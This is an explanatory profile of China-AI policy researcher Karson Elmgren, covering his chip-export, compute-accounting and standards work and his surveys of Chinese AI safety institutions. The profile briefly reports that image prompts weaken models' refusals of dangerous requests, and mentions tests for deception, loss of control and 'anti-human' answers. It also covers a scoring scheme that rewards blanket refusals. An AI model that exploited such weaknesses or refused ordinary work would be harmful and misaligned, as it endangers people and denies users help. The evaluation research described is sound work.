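# Karson Elmgren: Career and Research on Chinese AI Policy

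## Education, posts and early research at CSET

Karson Elmgren is an American researcher who studies China's policy on artificial intelligence. He is a Senior Researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. According to IAPS's staff page, he works on its International Strategy team and focuses on China. Most of his recent work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and how Chinese institutions handle its risks. It often covers AI safety institutes (AISIs), which are government-backed bodies that study and test for risks from advanced AI, though some now go by other names. He has surveyed China's counterparts to these institutes with Oliver Guest and Scott Singer. He also writes a newsletter called Logogram and traveled to China in 2026. He came to these subjects through language study, several policy jobs, and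 research on chips and technical standards.

### Training and languages

Elmgren holds two bachelor's degrees from the University of Texas, Austin, in Russian and Chinese language and area studies, and a master's in Security Studies from Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. He also studied at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow and at National Chengchi University in Taipei. These details come from his old staff page at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a technology policy think tank at Georgetown. None of his degrees is in computing, so he presumably learned the technical side of AI at work or on his own.

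In *Introducing Logogram*, the opening post of his newsletter, Elmgren writes that he has spent 16 years studying Chinese language, culture and history, and has studied, lived and worked in San Francisco, Shanghai, Washington and Taipei. The universities he attended are in Washington and Taipei. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so he may have worked for the company there. Nothing on his staff pages explains his time in Shanghai. He also describes himself as equally comfortable with Communist Party documents in the original Chinese and with new technical papers.

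### Posts

Before CSET, Elmgren worked with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; the Asia Society Policy Institute, the Asia Society's think tank; and the Truman National Security Project, a membership organization for people in foreign and security policy. CSET lists them in this order, without dates, and adds that there were others. Bios often start with the latest job, so Elmgren may have worked with Truman first and OpenAI last.

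Elmgren's bios at CSET, IAPS, the online magazine AI Frontiers and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, all mention OpenAI, but none gives his title, dates or duties there. CSET and AI Frontiers write that he worked "with" OpenAI and the other two that he worked "at" it, so the form of his employment is not quite clear either.

Elmgren's name is on a CSET brief of June 2022. That September, he was a research analyst there and talked to the trade outlet Supply Chain Daily about new restrictions on Nvidia and AMD, an interview that CSET noted under the title *Chipmaker faces heightened scrutiny over China exports* (2022). CSET still described him as one of its staff on May 24, 2023, when he discussed Nvidia's share price on the radio program Marketplace, in a segment called *How AI is reshaping the computer chip industry* (2023). *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour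 and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report he co-wrote, lists him as a former CSET analyst by the end of November, so he left at some point in those six months. At CSET he worked on the AI Assessment team, where he covered AI standards, testing and regulation as well as AI hardware, mostly in the United States and China.

Elmgren's next post was at RAND, a large research organization with close ties to the US government. His bio accompanying an AI Frontiers article of October 14, 2025 lists RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center but not IAPS, while a blog post of May 2026 places him at IAPS. If the bio was current, he moved between those dates. He may have moved earlier, since author bios are often out of date and people sometimes leave out a job they have just started. His start date at RAND is also uncertain.

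### Chips for the Chinese military

In June 2022 CSET published *Silicon Twist*, a policy brief by Ryan Fedasiuk (the lead author), Elmgren and Ellen Lu. *Silicon Twist* examines how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), obtains AI chips, which developers use to train machine-learning systems. The three looked for graphics processing units (GPUs), certain application-specific chips, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a buyer can reconfigure after purchase.

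PLA units and state-owned defense companies post many of their purchases online, and the authors collected those from 2020. According to Ramish Zafar's article for the hardware site Wccftech, *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, they began with 66,321 tenders and kept the 21,088 that sought equipment, including technology products. They then searched for keywords such as "processor" and "GPU", which left 323 contracts. Of those, 24 explicitly mentioned the advanced chip types, and 11 of the 24 also gave the number of units the buyer wanted, for a total of 97 chips.

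The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of the chips, but most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan and South Korea. CSET also searched for orders of high-end chips from Chinese designers, including Huawei's HiSilicon, Sugon and Phytium, and reports that it found none.

Every contract went to one of seven Chinese intermediaries rather than to an American seller. The authors believed that one of them, Sitonholy (Tianjin), was an official Nvidia distribution partner that also supplied Chinese universities. Another, Beijing Hengsheng Technology, looked to them like a front company, partly because dozens of other Beijing consulting firms used the same email addresses.

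The brief concludes that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export license from the United States or anyone else. The news site FedScoop quoted the reasons in a report that CSET reproduces. None of the seven sellers was on the Commerce Department's Entity List or its Military End User List, which name foreign buyers subject to special restrictions. Most of the orders were for GPUs, which were not a controlled product at the time. The rule on military end users also did not cover chips made in and shipped from a factory outside the United States, even if an American company had designed them. On this evidence, the PLA had little need to smuggle chips, because its suppliers could buy the same ones as everyone else in China.

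The 24 contracts cover only part of the PLA's AI chip purchases, as the authors knew. Zafar notes that the PLA also awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020, any of which could have involved AI hardware. A keyword search also misses contracts for complete servers or surveillance systems that don't name the processor, and the brief warns that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private firms that use American chips. The true number of chips is surely higher than 97. The absence of Chinese-designed chips calls for more caution, since a military that wanted to hide its domestic suppliers would classify those orders.

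A contract award shows that a unit wanted a chip and chose a seller for it. The researchers could not check whether the chips arrived, though they thought the sellers could supply them. CSET's one-page summary of the brief is less careful, stating that the cases "prove" that the PLA gains access to US-designed chips through intermediaries. It would have been safer to say that the PLA orders chips this way.

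The authors rejected two obvious policy responses. One was to target the intermediaries, which they compared to a game of whack-a-mole. There are many possible vendors, and chips in transit "do not carry an easily observable signature", as they wrote in a passage quoted in Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022). The other was a full embargo on AI chips for China. They estimated that China accounted for about a quarter of the world's AI chip consumption, so American designers would lose billions of dollars a year, and they doubted that Taipei and Seoul would cooperate.

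Elmgren and co-authors proposed basing export controls on a chip's physical and technical characteristics, rather than on the existing criteria of who the buyer was and how the buyer meant to use it. Regulators would then not have to work out which of many distributors sold to the military. But the new controls would also affect civilian customers, and they would fail unless the countries where the chips were made applied them too. The co-authors therefore wanted Washington to bring in Taiwan and South Korea. They also wanted it to assign more analysts to open Chinese-language sources. They wrote that whether the United States should try to manage the PLA's chip supply at all involved "too many unknown variables to answer confidently".

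In August 2022, within months of the brief's publication, American officials told Nvidia to stop exporting two AI chips to China. In October, according to SupplyChainBrain, the Biden administration cut China off from certain chips made anywhere in the world with US tools, which partly closed the gap for foreign-made chips. The timing alone does not show that the brief influenced the decision. The Trump administration has since partly reversed this policy. According to The Cipher Brief, it has allowed conditional sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

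Researchers have since repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, written for the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies in the supply network, where Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu had found seven. The PLA went on acquiring Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, years after the controls began. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, maps routes through universities and Southeast Asian transshipment. These findings complicate the 2022 proposal but do not refute it. Controls on what a chip can do were supposed to spare regulators from pursuing individual vendors, which they still have to do. A license requirement at least makes the trade riskier for the seller, but enforcement turned out to matter as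 much as the wording of the rule. The 2022 finding about domestic chips is also dated. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a PLA that runs a growing share of Huawei processors while it continues to buy from Nvidia (FDD, 2026).

### Counting computing power

While at CSET, Elmgren co-wrote an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy. Its starting point is roughly that if powerful chips matter so much, someone has to be able to measure their use. CSET lists his co-authors as Krystal Jackson and Jacob Feldgoise, both also at CSET, and Andrew Critch.

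Their subject is compute, the processing resources that a task such as training an AI model uses. In the article, which is on CSET's website, they argue that the field needs a generally accepted way of counting compute and doesn't have one. They mainly compare compute with money. A company with accounts at several banks can combine them in one set of books by following Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, and investors can then compare it with other companies. Large firms track compute with their own internal systems, and cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft offer their own tools, so the totals are not comparable between companies, or sometimes between divisions of the same company.

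The authors expect several benefits. Small companies would not have to invent a bookkeeping system. Researchers could study who has access to compute. Environmental estimates would improve, since developers who report the energy used to train a finished model usually leave out the earlier training runs.

The paper's discussion of risk connects to Elmgren's later interests. Larger AI systems can show abilities that smaller ones lacked entirely, so the paper recommends that organizations consider extra safeguards and tests as systems grow. This requires an agreed measure of size. If one laboratory counted only its final training run and another also counted every failed attempt, a rule that applies above a fixed amount of compute would treat two identical projects differently.

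The paper calls compute a "rough proxy" for what a model can do, and it has become rougher. According to The Cipher Brief, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model came close to the reasoning abilities of OpenAI's o1 without the most advanced restricted chips. As methods become more efficient, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models over time. This weakens the case for using compute to measure danger, but not the case for using it to keep consistent records.

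They asked standards bodies, including NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), ISO and IEEE, to begin work with the companies that already had internal systems. Progress was slow. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies only two earlier sets of open guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the other in draft guidelines on general-purpose AI. The paper's own principles would have developers count everything a project spends except the compute behind existing open resources and any activity whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. Those exclusions make sense for deciding which projects need oversight, since a safety test should not push a model over a legal threshold. They don't make sense for a carbon estimate, because the excluded work still uses electricity. Jackson, Elmgren, Feldgoise and Critch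 hoped that one standard could serve budgets, the environment and risk together, but these purposes may require more than one.

### Lessons from older standards

*Repurposing the Wheel*, the workshop report of November 2023, covers standards more generally. CSET ran the workshop with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, in five sessions between July and October 2022. Invited speakers told participants from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments how standards had developed in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. In the final session, the participants identified common themes, from which Mina Narayanan, Alexandra Seymour, Heather Frase and Elmgren drew six lessons and 11 recommendations. The project relied on analogies with these older fields and did not test any standards on AI systems, so the strength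 of each analogy depends on how closely the field resembles AI.

The paper examines that likeness most closely for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration offers a faster route to market for a new device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technical features must raise no new safety or efficacy concerns. This route saves a lot of testing, but it has a flaw called predicate creep. A manufacturer can make a series of small changes, each accepted as equivalent to the last version, and the device eventually sold may have little in common with the one originally tested.

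The authors argue that AI makes the problem worse. Developers adjust models continually, so a model drifts away from any earlier version that might serve as the comparison. Engineers can usually trace a hazard in a pacemaker to a known feature, such as the strength of a current, but nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data or size will affect a model. Two systems that match at release may also behave differently in different surroundings. The authors conclude that equivalence holds only roughly, and only for systems not yet in use. They recommend that government agencies decide in advance how much change should trigger a new test.

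A related recommendation is that the US Department of Defense set separate triggers for testing AI. The amount of testing often depends on how much a system costs, and programs above about $3 billion in procurement get the closest scrutiny. That works tolerably for ships and aircraft, but cheap software that gives a commander bad advice would fall below the threshold.

International regulators judge how dangerous a bank's collapse would be by its size, its complexity, its activity across borders, its links to other institutions and how easily others could replace it. The authors see a parallel in AI models that many products share, because a flaw in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would probably affect the shopping and messaging applications that ran on it. The authors suggest that operators of critical infrastructure track comparable indicators for their AI systems. Another observation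 from the same session was that when regulators let large banks choose a debt level within a permitted range, the banks typically picked the riskiest level allowed because it was the most profitable. Anyone who writes a range into an AI standard should expect companies to choose whichever end suits them.

The authors took the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, as a model for helping small firms. OSHA keeps its advisers separate from its inspectors. A small business can ask for a free consultation, the consultants do not report violations to the enforcement staff, and inspections stop until the case closes. The authors proposed that Congress set up a pilot office of this kind for AI in the Commerce Department. They also took OSHA as a warning, because between 1981 and 2010 it took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, which would be far too slow for AI. Private bodies move faster,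 as the green building case showed, but companies may shop around for the most lenient certifier unless somebody accredits the certifiers.

The boldest recommendation is for an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak enforcement and a "black list" of the worst. Of the 98 countries it had listed, 72 had made reforms and come off the lists. The authors propose that the United States start G7 talks on similar lists for AI, which would name companies as well as countries.

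The figure is impressive, but it does not isolate the effect of publicity. Member states also apply tighter checks to transactions with a black-listed country, and sometimes countermeasures, so the shame comes with a financial penalty. The report specifies no equivalent penalty for a company that releases unsafe models. Without one, an AI black list would work only if customers and governments cared about it. It is also unclear who would decide which companies to list. Money laundering has international rules for judging countries, whereas the report describes AI standards as "still in a nascent stage".

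Much of the report addresses the American government of late 2023 and ties its advice to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30 that year, so that advice is now dated. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a paper on what the new government institutes could add to standards for frontier AI, still cites the report for its general argument that standards are needed because they give people consistent measurements and shared norms, so that different systems can work together.

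## Surveys of China's AI safety institutions, with Oliver Guest and Scott Singer

The United States and the United Kingdom set up the first AISIs in late 2023, and Japan, Singapore and others followed. China had no official counterpart until February 2025, when a group of existing institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). In October 2024, Elmgren and Oliver Guest, an IAPS researcher who works on the international governance of advanced AI, published a survey of Chinese institutions that already did work similar to that of AISIs. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, commented on the survey. He was later the lead author of *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a Carnegie paper on CnAISDA that he wrote with Elmgren and Guest. The three also wrote a shorter article in October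 2025.

IAPS published the 2024 survey, but Elmgren was probably an outside co-author. The author notes in the June 2025 Carnegie paper and IAPS's notice of that paper both list only Guest as affiliated with IAPS.

### Finding counterparts in 2024

Foreign AISIs that wanted to discuss AI safety with China had no obvious institution to contact. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), Elmgren and Guest looked for government-linked Chinese bodies that did similar work to the US and UK institutes, and suggested what to discuss with each. They added that a recommendation was not a blanket approval of cooperation. They also thought their profiles of these bodies would help people predict the priorities of any Chinese AISI that grew out of them.

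They took their definition of an AISI's work from an earlier paper that Guest co-wrote, which lists three core functions: technical research, setting standards, and promoting cooperation at home and abroad. The research includes evaluations, which test whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or a tendency to use them.

The authors read selected English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including publications by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization. They also ran Mandarin searches on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, using two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute" and combinations of "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They then repeated the searches on Chinese government websites.

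To be included in the survey, an institution had to perform at least one of the three functions and either belong to the government or have close links to it. If the function was a minor part of its work, there had to be more than one sign of it, such as several publications. The requirement for government links excluded most university groups and companies. The survey also excluded bodies that only fund research, such as the National Natural Science Foundation.

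The main difficulty is that the Mandarin word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so a search for AI safety also finds work on cybersecurity and censorship. Elmgren and Guest therefore describe what each institution tests or writes about. They also used Concordia AI as a guide, which may have made some institutions easier to find, since Concordia works with some of the bodies in the survey. The Mandarin searches should have reduced that bias.

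The authors identified five institutions as the most promising contacts. For evaluations, they recommended the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within China's industry ministry. CAICT runs a large testing program and leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which probably gives it considerable influence over companies.

They recommended Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed AI developer, for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. The lab mainly exists to support the Chinese AI industry, but its researchers had published several relevant safety tests. In one, MM-SafetyBench, they found that models that accept images are less likely to refuse a dangerous request if it comes with a related picture, such as a question about how to make a bomb alongside a photo of one. Another, SALAD-Bench, includes requests for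 help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The case for international cooperation was weaker, because although the authors understood that the lab wanted to do more of it, they knew of no international cooperation event that the lab had organized.

For standards, they chose TC260, a cybersecurity committee within the national standards body. In February 2024 TC260 issued a standard for testing generative AI, with procedures to check for bias, privacy violations and political content. The standard also encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but contained no tests for them. TC260 then began to turn it into a more authoritative national standard, and the first draft left out the passage on long-term risks. A framework TC260 published in September 2024 discusses loss of human control, but it is voluntary.

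The last two recommendations were for international cooperation. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University does policy research, so it is less like an AISI than the others. But its leaders are well connected to policymakers, it holds an annual forum with foreign experts, and its staff take part in unofficial "track II" dialogues. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, co-hosted one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements about extreme risks.

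BAAI also has an evaluation platform, FlagEval, which illustrates the *ānquán* problem. Its "safety and values" section checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks or reveals private information, but also whether it harms the national image or slanders the Communist Party. FlagEval had no tests of whether a model could escape human control.

Elmgren and Guest advised caution about two other important bodies. Peng Cheng Lab, whose director has written in detail about AI risks, is a major center for training in cyber offense and defense and collaborates with a military university. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews generative AI products before their public release. Elmgren and Guest thought this agency would probably make the decision if the state ever blocked a model on safety grounds. But it is also China's main online censor, and they warned that technical cooperation could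 contribute to human rights abuses. The five institutions they recommended are therefore the most suitable contacts, but not necessarily the most powerful bodies.

### What CAICT's Fangsheng tests measure

CAICT's evaluation platform is called Fangsheng, after the earliest standardized measure in Chinese history. It tests capabilities and commercial maturity as well as safety. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organizations, including Huawei and Baidu. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since they can show customers a good score.

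The safety component has 400,000 questions in Chinese, some with images or video. They cover social ethics, leaks of personal or corporate data, and "bottom lines and red lines", meaning politically sensitive and illegal content. In the first round, in early 2024, CAICT put 7,343 of these questions to eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 2.

Each model received two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions the model answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts refusals as successes. If a model gave 60 good answers to 100 questions, refused 30 and answered 10 badly, it would score 60 percent for responsibility and 90 percent for safety. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility, so the safety score alone doesn't show whether a model is useful. CAICT published the scores without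 the models' names, so outsiders could not tell which models had done badly.

In a 2024 report on Fangsheng, CAICT compared latent safety risks from AI to a "sword of Damocles" and cited computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI might take over. The questions that seem closest to this concern are under the heading "AI consciousness", which covers "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". Elmgren and Guest considered whether "rights" was a misprint for "power". The Mandarin words for the two are both pronounced *quánlì* and differ by one character, and CAICT's infographic had two obvious typos. "Power-seeking" would also have been a more familiar worry in AI safety. They kept "rights" because at least two Chinese legal sources use the same phrase when discussing AI systems that might ask for rights.

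On either reading, the test is much narrower than Hinton's concern because it only records what a model writes in response to a question. A model can write something hostile without being able to act on it, and a dangerous model might answer politely. Elmgren and Guest could not tell whether CAICT took hostile answers as signs of a model's real aims or just worried about their effect on users.

### The launch of CnAISDA

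In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a companion piece for the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2024, Elmgren and Guest discussed why China had not yet set up an AISI. Beijing and Shanghai had each created a local body that seemed to want national status. Elmgren and Guest wrote that copying an American and British invention might look bad for a country that wants to lead AI governance, and that it would look worse if the other institutes then refused to admit China to their network. They thought any Chinese AISI would probably draw on existing bodies, perhaps as a "consortium", and suggested Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as a natural leader.

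CnAISDA appeared three months later as a consortium, with Yao among its leading figures. For the Carnegie paper, Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and reviewed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to trace its origins. They describe a small group of well-connected experts who had worried about catastrophic AI risks for years. The US and UK institutes, announced at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, gave these experts a model. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AISI. A month later, the Third Plenum, a Communist Party meeting that sets long-term policy, called for an AI safety supervision system. After months of rumors and rival bids, CnAISDA debuted alongside the Paris AI Action Summit.

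The authors think the coalition design spared the government from choosing a winner among these rivals. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organizations. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where several of its main figures are also based. Besides Yao, they include Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council and heads the Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, was not listed on the website, but she announced CnAISDA in Paris and in a newspaper article. Another prominent member is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also runs Beijing's local institute.

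Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the US and UK institutes, which test models from companies in their own countries, CnAISDA showed few signs of testing Chinese companies' models. Its name also seems to depend on the audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Mandarin.

The English and Chinese versions of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris differ in a similar way, which the Carnegie paper does not discuss. The English version asks for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version, which the paper also reprints, asks for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Thresholds are a firmer proposal because people can check whether a model has crossed them.

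Five days before the launch, Stanford's DigiChina project published an independent account, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its list of eight members, taken from CnAISDA's website, can be compared with the 2024 recommendations.

| Institution | Elmgren and Guest's recommendation, 2024 | CnAISDA member, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Evaluations | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Technical research, evaluations, international cooperation | Yes |
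| BAAI | International cooperation | Yes |
| Institute for AI International Governance | International cooperation | Through Tsinghua University |
| TC260 | Standards | No |
| Peking University | None | Yes |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None | Yes |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | None | Yes |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | None | Yes |

Four of the five recommended institutions joined, directly or through a parent university. This is a good result for the survey, although almost any national coalition would have included Tsinghua and the best-known state-backed laboratories. TC260's absence is also unsurprising, since it mostly writes domestic standards. Peng Cheng Lab and the Cyberspace Administration, the two bodies the authors had advised caution about, are also missing from the list.

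IAPS says in an August 2025 note on its page for *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* that the survey describes most of CnAISDA's members. The survey profiles four of the eight members on DigiChina's list, so "most" is a slight overstatement. Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates industry associations and does some work for the military industry. They guess that it either provides administrative support or represents the development side. Because CCID is a member, foreign institutes cannot avoid military ties just by dealing with CnAISDA instead of Peng Cheng Lab.

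The survey also missed a clue from September 2024, a month before it came out. Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a direct translation of CnAISDA's Mandarin name. The survey's section on would-be AISIs covers a different network, which Zeng had announced in June, and gives good reasons to doubt that network's importance.

### Is China serious?

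Singer, Elmgren and Guest returned to the subject in October 2025 with the AI Frontiers article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* They asked whether CnAISDA reflected a real national commitment or was mostly talk, and found evidence for both.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organized by CAICT's industry alliance. These closely resembled the commitments that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May, when they agreed to define levels of risk that would trigger safety measures. CnAISDA reissued the Chinese commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not take part in this second round. The article doesn't explain why, so its absence may or may not reflect an objection. Signing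 is also weak evidence that a company will comply. According to the article, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

Shanghai AI Lab's actions are better evidence. With Concordia AI, the lab published a framework for monitoring and managing frontier risks, then used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. Its researchers also used Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software. The authors considered this a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception. It is less clear that CnAISDA deserves the credit, since the lab had published safety tests since 2023 and might well have done this work without CnAISDA.

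But CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The UK institute started with £50 million a year and has employed more than 100 people. The Third Plenum had called for a system to supervise AI, but CnAISDA, which emerged in Paris, was a platform for talking to foreigners. China's diplomacy also focused increasingly on spreading AI to other countries. At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

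The authors saw promising technical work and some convergence with foreign practice, but they judged frontier safety to be a lower priority in China than AI development and economic growth. CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on global-scale risks. They wrote that it would be stronger evidence of concern among China's leaders if CnAISDA took on a domestic role.

In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, one of the five contacts recommended in 2024, on the Entity List, which bars American organizations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The authors expected the listing to discourage people from talking to BAAI, even though it does not forbid conversation.

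### Influence inside the Chinese state

DigiChina also saw CnAISDA as a coalition that would give China a place in international discussions, but was more cautious about its status. Just before the launch, it found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office. It also noted that balancing security and development is a core message of Xi Jinping's, so the association's name need not reflect any fear of catastrophe. CAICT had published an AI security framework as early as 2018, using *ānquán* in a somewhat different sense.

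Fu Ying later wrote that CnAISDA had government support, and by October 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed it. Whether CnAISDA influences the government is less clear. Singer and colleagues thought the government's main motive was probably to take part in global discussions, but they also suggested that the experts around CnAISDA might be shaping the leadership's thinking. They cited an April 2025 Politburo study session, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

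This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Third Plenum had asked for a supervision system seven months before CnAISDA existed, and ministries and security agencies also advise the leadership. Public documents rarely show whose advice prevailed in a private meeting. Interviews can help, but people close to CnAISDA have a reason to emphasize their importance. A binding requirement to test for severe risks, or a decision by the Cyberspace Administration to hold back a dangerous model, would be much better evidence.

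Events in 2026 mostly fit the authors' view of China's priorities. In July, China launched the Shanghai-based organization that Li had announced, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. In September, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as largely confident that AI is governable. These events do not show what CnAISDA did that year or whether its members were involved in any of them.

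The same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for quickly establishing a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Third Plenum had set a similar goal more than two years earlier, so Chen seems to have thought the work was unfinished. Since he runs China's main intelligence agency, he may have been thinking of espionage as much as of models that escape human control.

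## Reading Chinese scientists and policy documents in the original

Elmgren started Logogram in early 2026 because he thought English-language readers were still missing important information about Chinese AI, or getting it without the context they needed. He considers machine translation generally excellent, but writes in his opening post that it leaves too much to chance when exact wording matters, as it often does in policy documents.

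The newsletter's name illustrates what he means. Most Chinese characters are logograms, which stand for words, but English speakers often take them for small pictures (pictograms) or symbols of ideas (ideograms). A few are, such as 山 ("mountain"), which is a picture of one, and 中 ("middle"), which shows the idea. Elmgren thinks it's hard to understand how Chinese works without knowing this, and that people with a loose grasp of China's institutions or of AI have the same problem. The name also alludes to Aristotle's *logos*, persuasion through evidence and logic rather than authority or emotion.

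Two of the early posts put this into practice, one on a disputed term in Chinese policy and the other on three scientists. A later post, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposes a way for the two governments to notify each other of emergencies. It also mentions that Elmgren has become Research Manager of IAPS's International Strategy team because Oliver Guest left for the UK AISI.

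### Did China set out to build AGI in 2017?

The disputed term is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence" and the first two mean roughly "general" or "all-purpose". The term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually refers to a system that could learn any intellectual task a human can. It can also be translated as "general-purpose AI", which could just mean a model that handles many kinds of work, as today's chatbots do. The choice matters because Americans often cite China as a reason to race toward AGI. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire it.

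Elmgren's post is about the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's State Council issued in 2017. In the opening lines, which appear on Reletter's *Logogram* page, he describes the plan as essentially the starting point of Communist Party thinking on modern AI. He concludes in the title that the plan "did not include a goal of building AGI". In the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a reader who found the essay compelling recommended it and said it argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation.

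The plan's stated objectives support him. *Full Translation*, the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), gives them in three steps. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the world's leaders and make progress in areas such as big data, swarm intelligence and autonomous systems. By 2025 it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies at a world-leading level and a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary center of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. AGI is not among the objectives. The closest is probably the call for breakthroughs in "brain-inspired intelligence" by 2030, but that describes a research method and doesn't specify how capable the result should be.

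Kyle Chan, a RAND researcher whose analysis *Does China Care About AGI?* is on the site Personal Learnings, found the disputed term once elsewhere in the plan, in a phrase about research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories. That phrase describes one research topic in a very long document. It may not refer to general AI, because the Chinese grammar doesn't show whether "general" modifies "artificial intelligence" or "mathematical models."

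The best-known case for the opposite view is Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025). Johnson argues that Beijing has had AGI in view since 2017 and has gradually made it an explicit goal. He cites two phrases from the 2017 plan, the one about mathematical models and another about AI with "strong generalization capabilities". The second is weak evidence, because in machine learning "generalization" ordinarily means that a model works on data it wasn't trained on, as a good spam filter does. Johnson also writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the Chinese term by name, although he has just quoted the plan using it.

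Johnson's evidence from later years is better, though uneven. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, and in 2023 the city promised to explore new paths to 通用人工智能 through robotics and brain-inspired systems. These sound like AGI, but Johnson also counts contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for *applications* of 通用人工智能, which drew hundreds of companies and project teams. A contest like that only makes sense for technology people can already use. He also treats the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 as a commitment to AGI, but the passages he quotes are about spreading models and agents through the economy, and Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in it.

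Some of Elmgren's former colleagues deny that the term is ambiguous. In Kuo's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, an interview for The Diplomat, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET say that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI. Their team studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. A CSET study of Chinese research papers from 2018 to 2022 also opens by stating that the 2017 plan announced China's intent to create AGI, which Elmgren denies.

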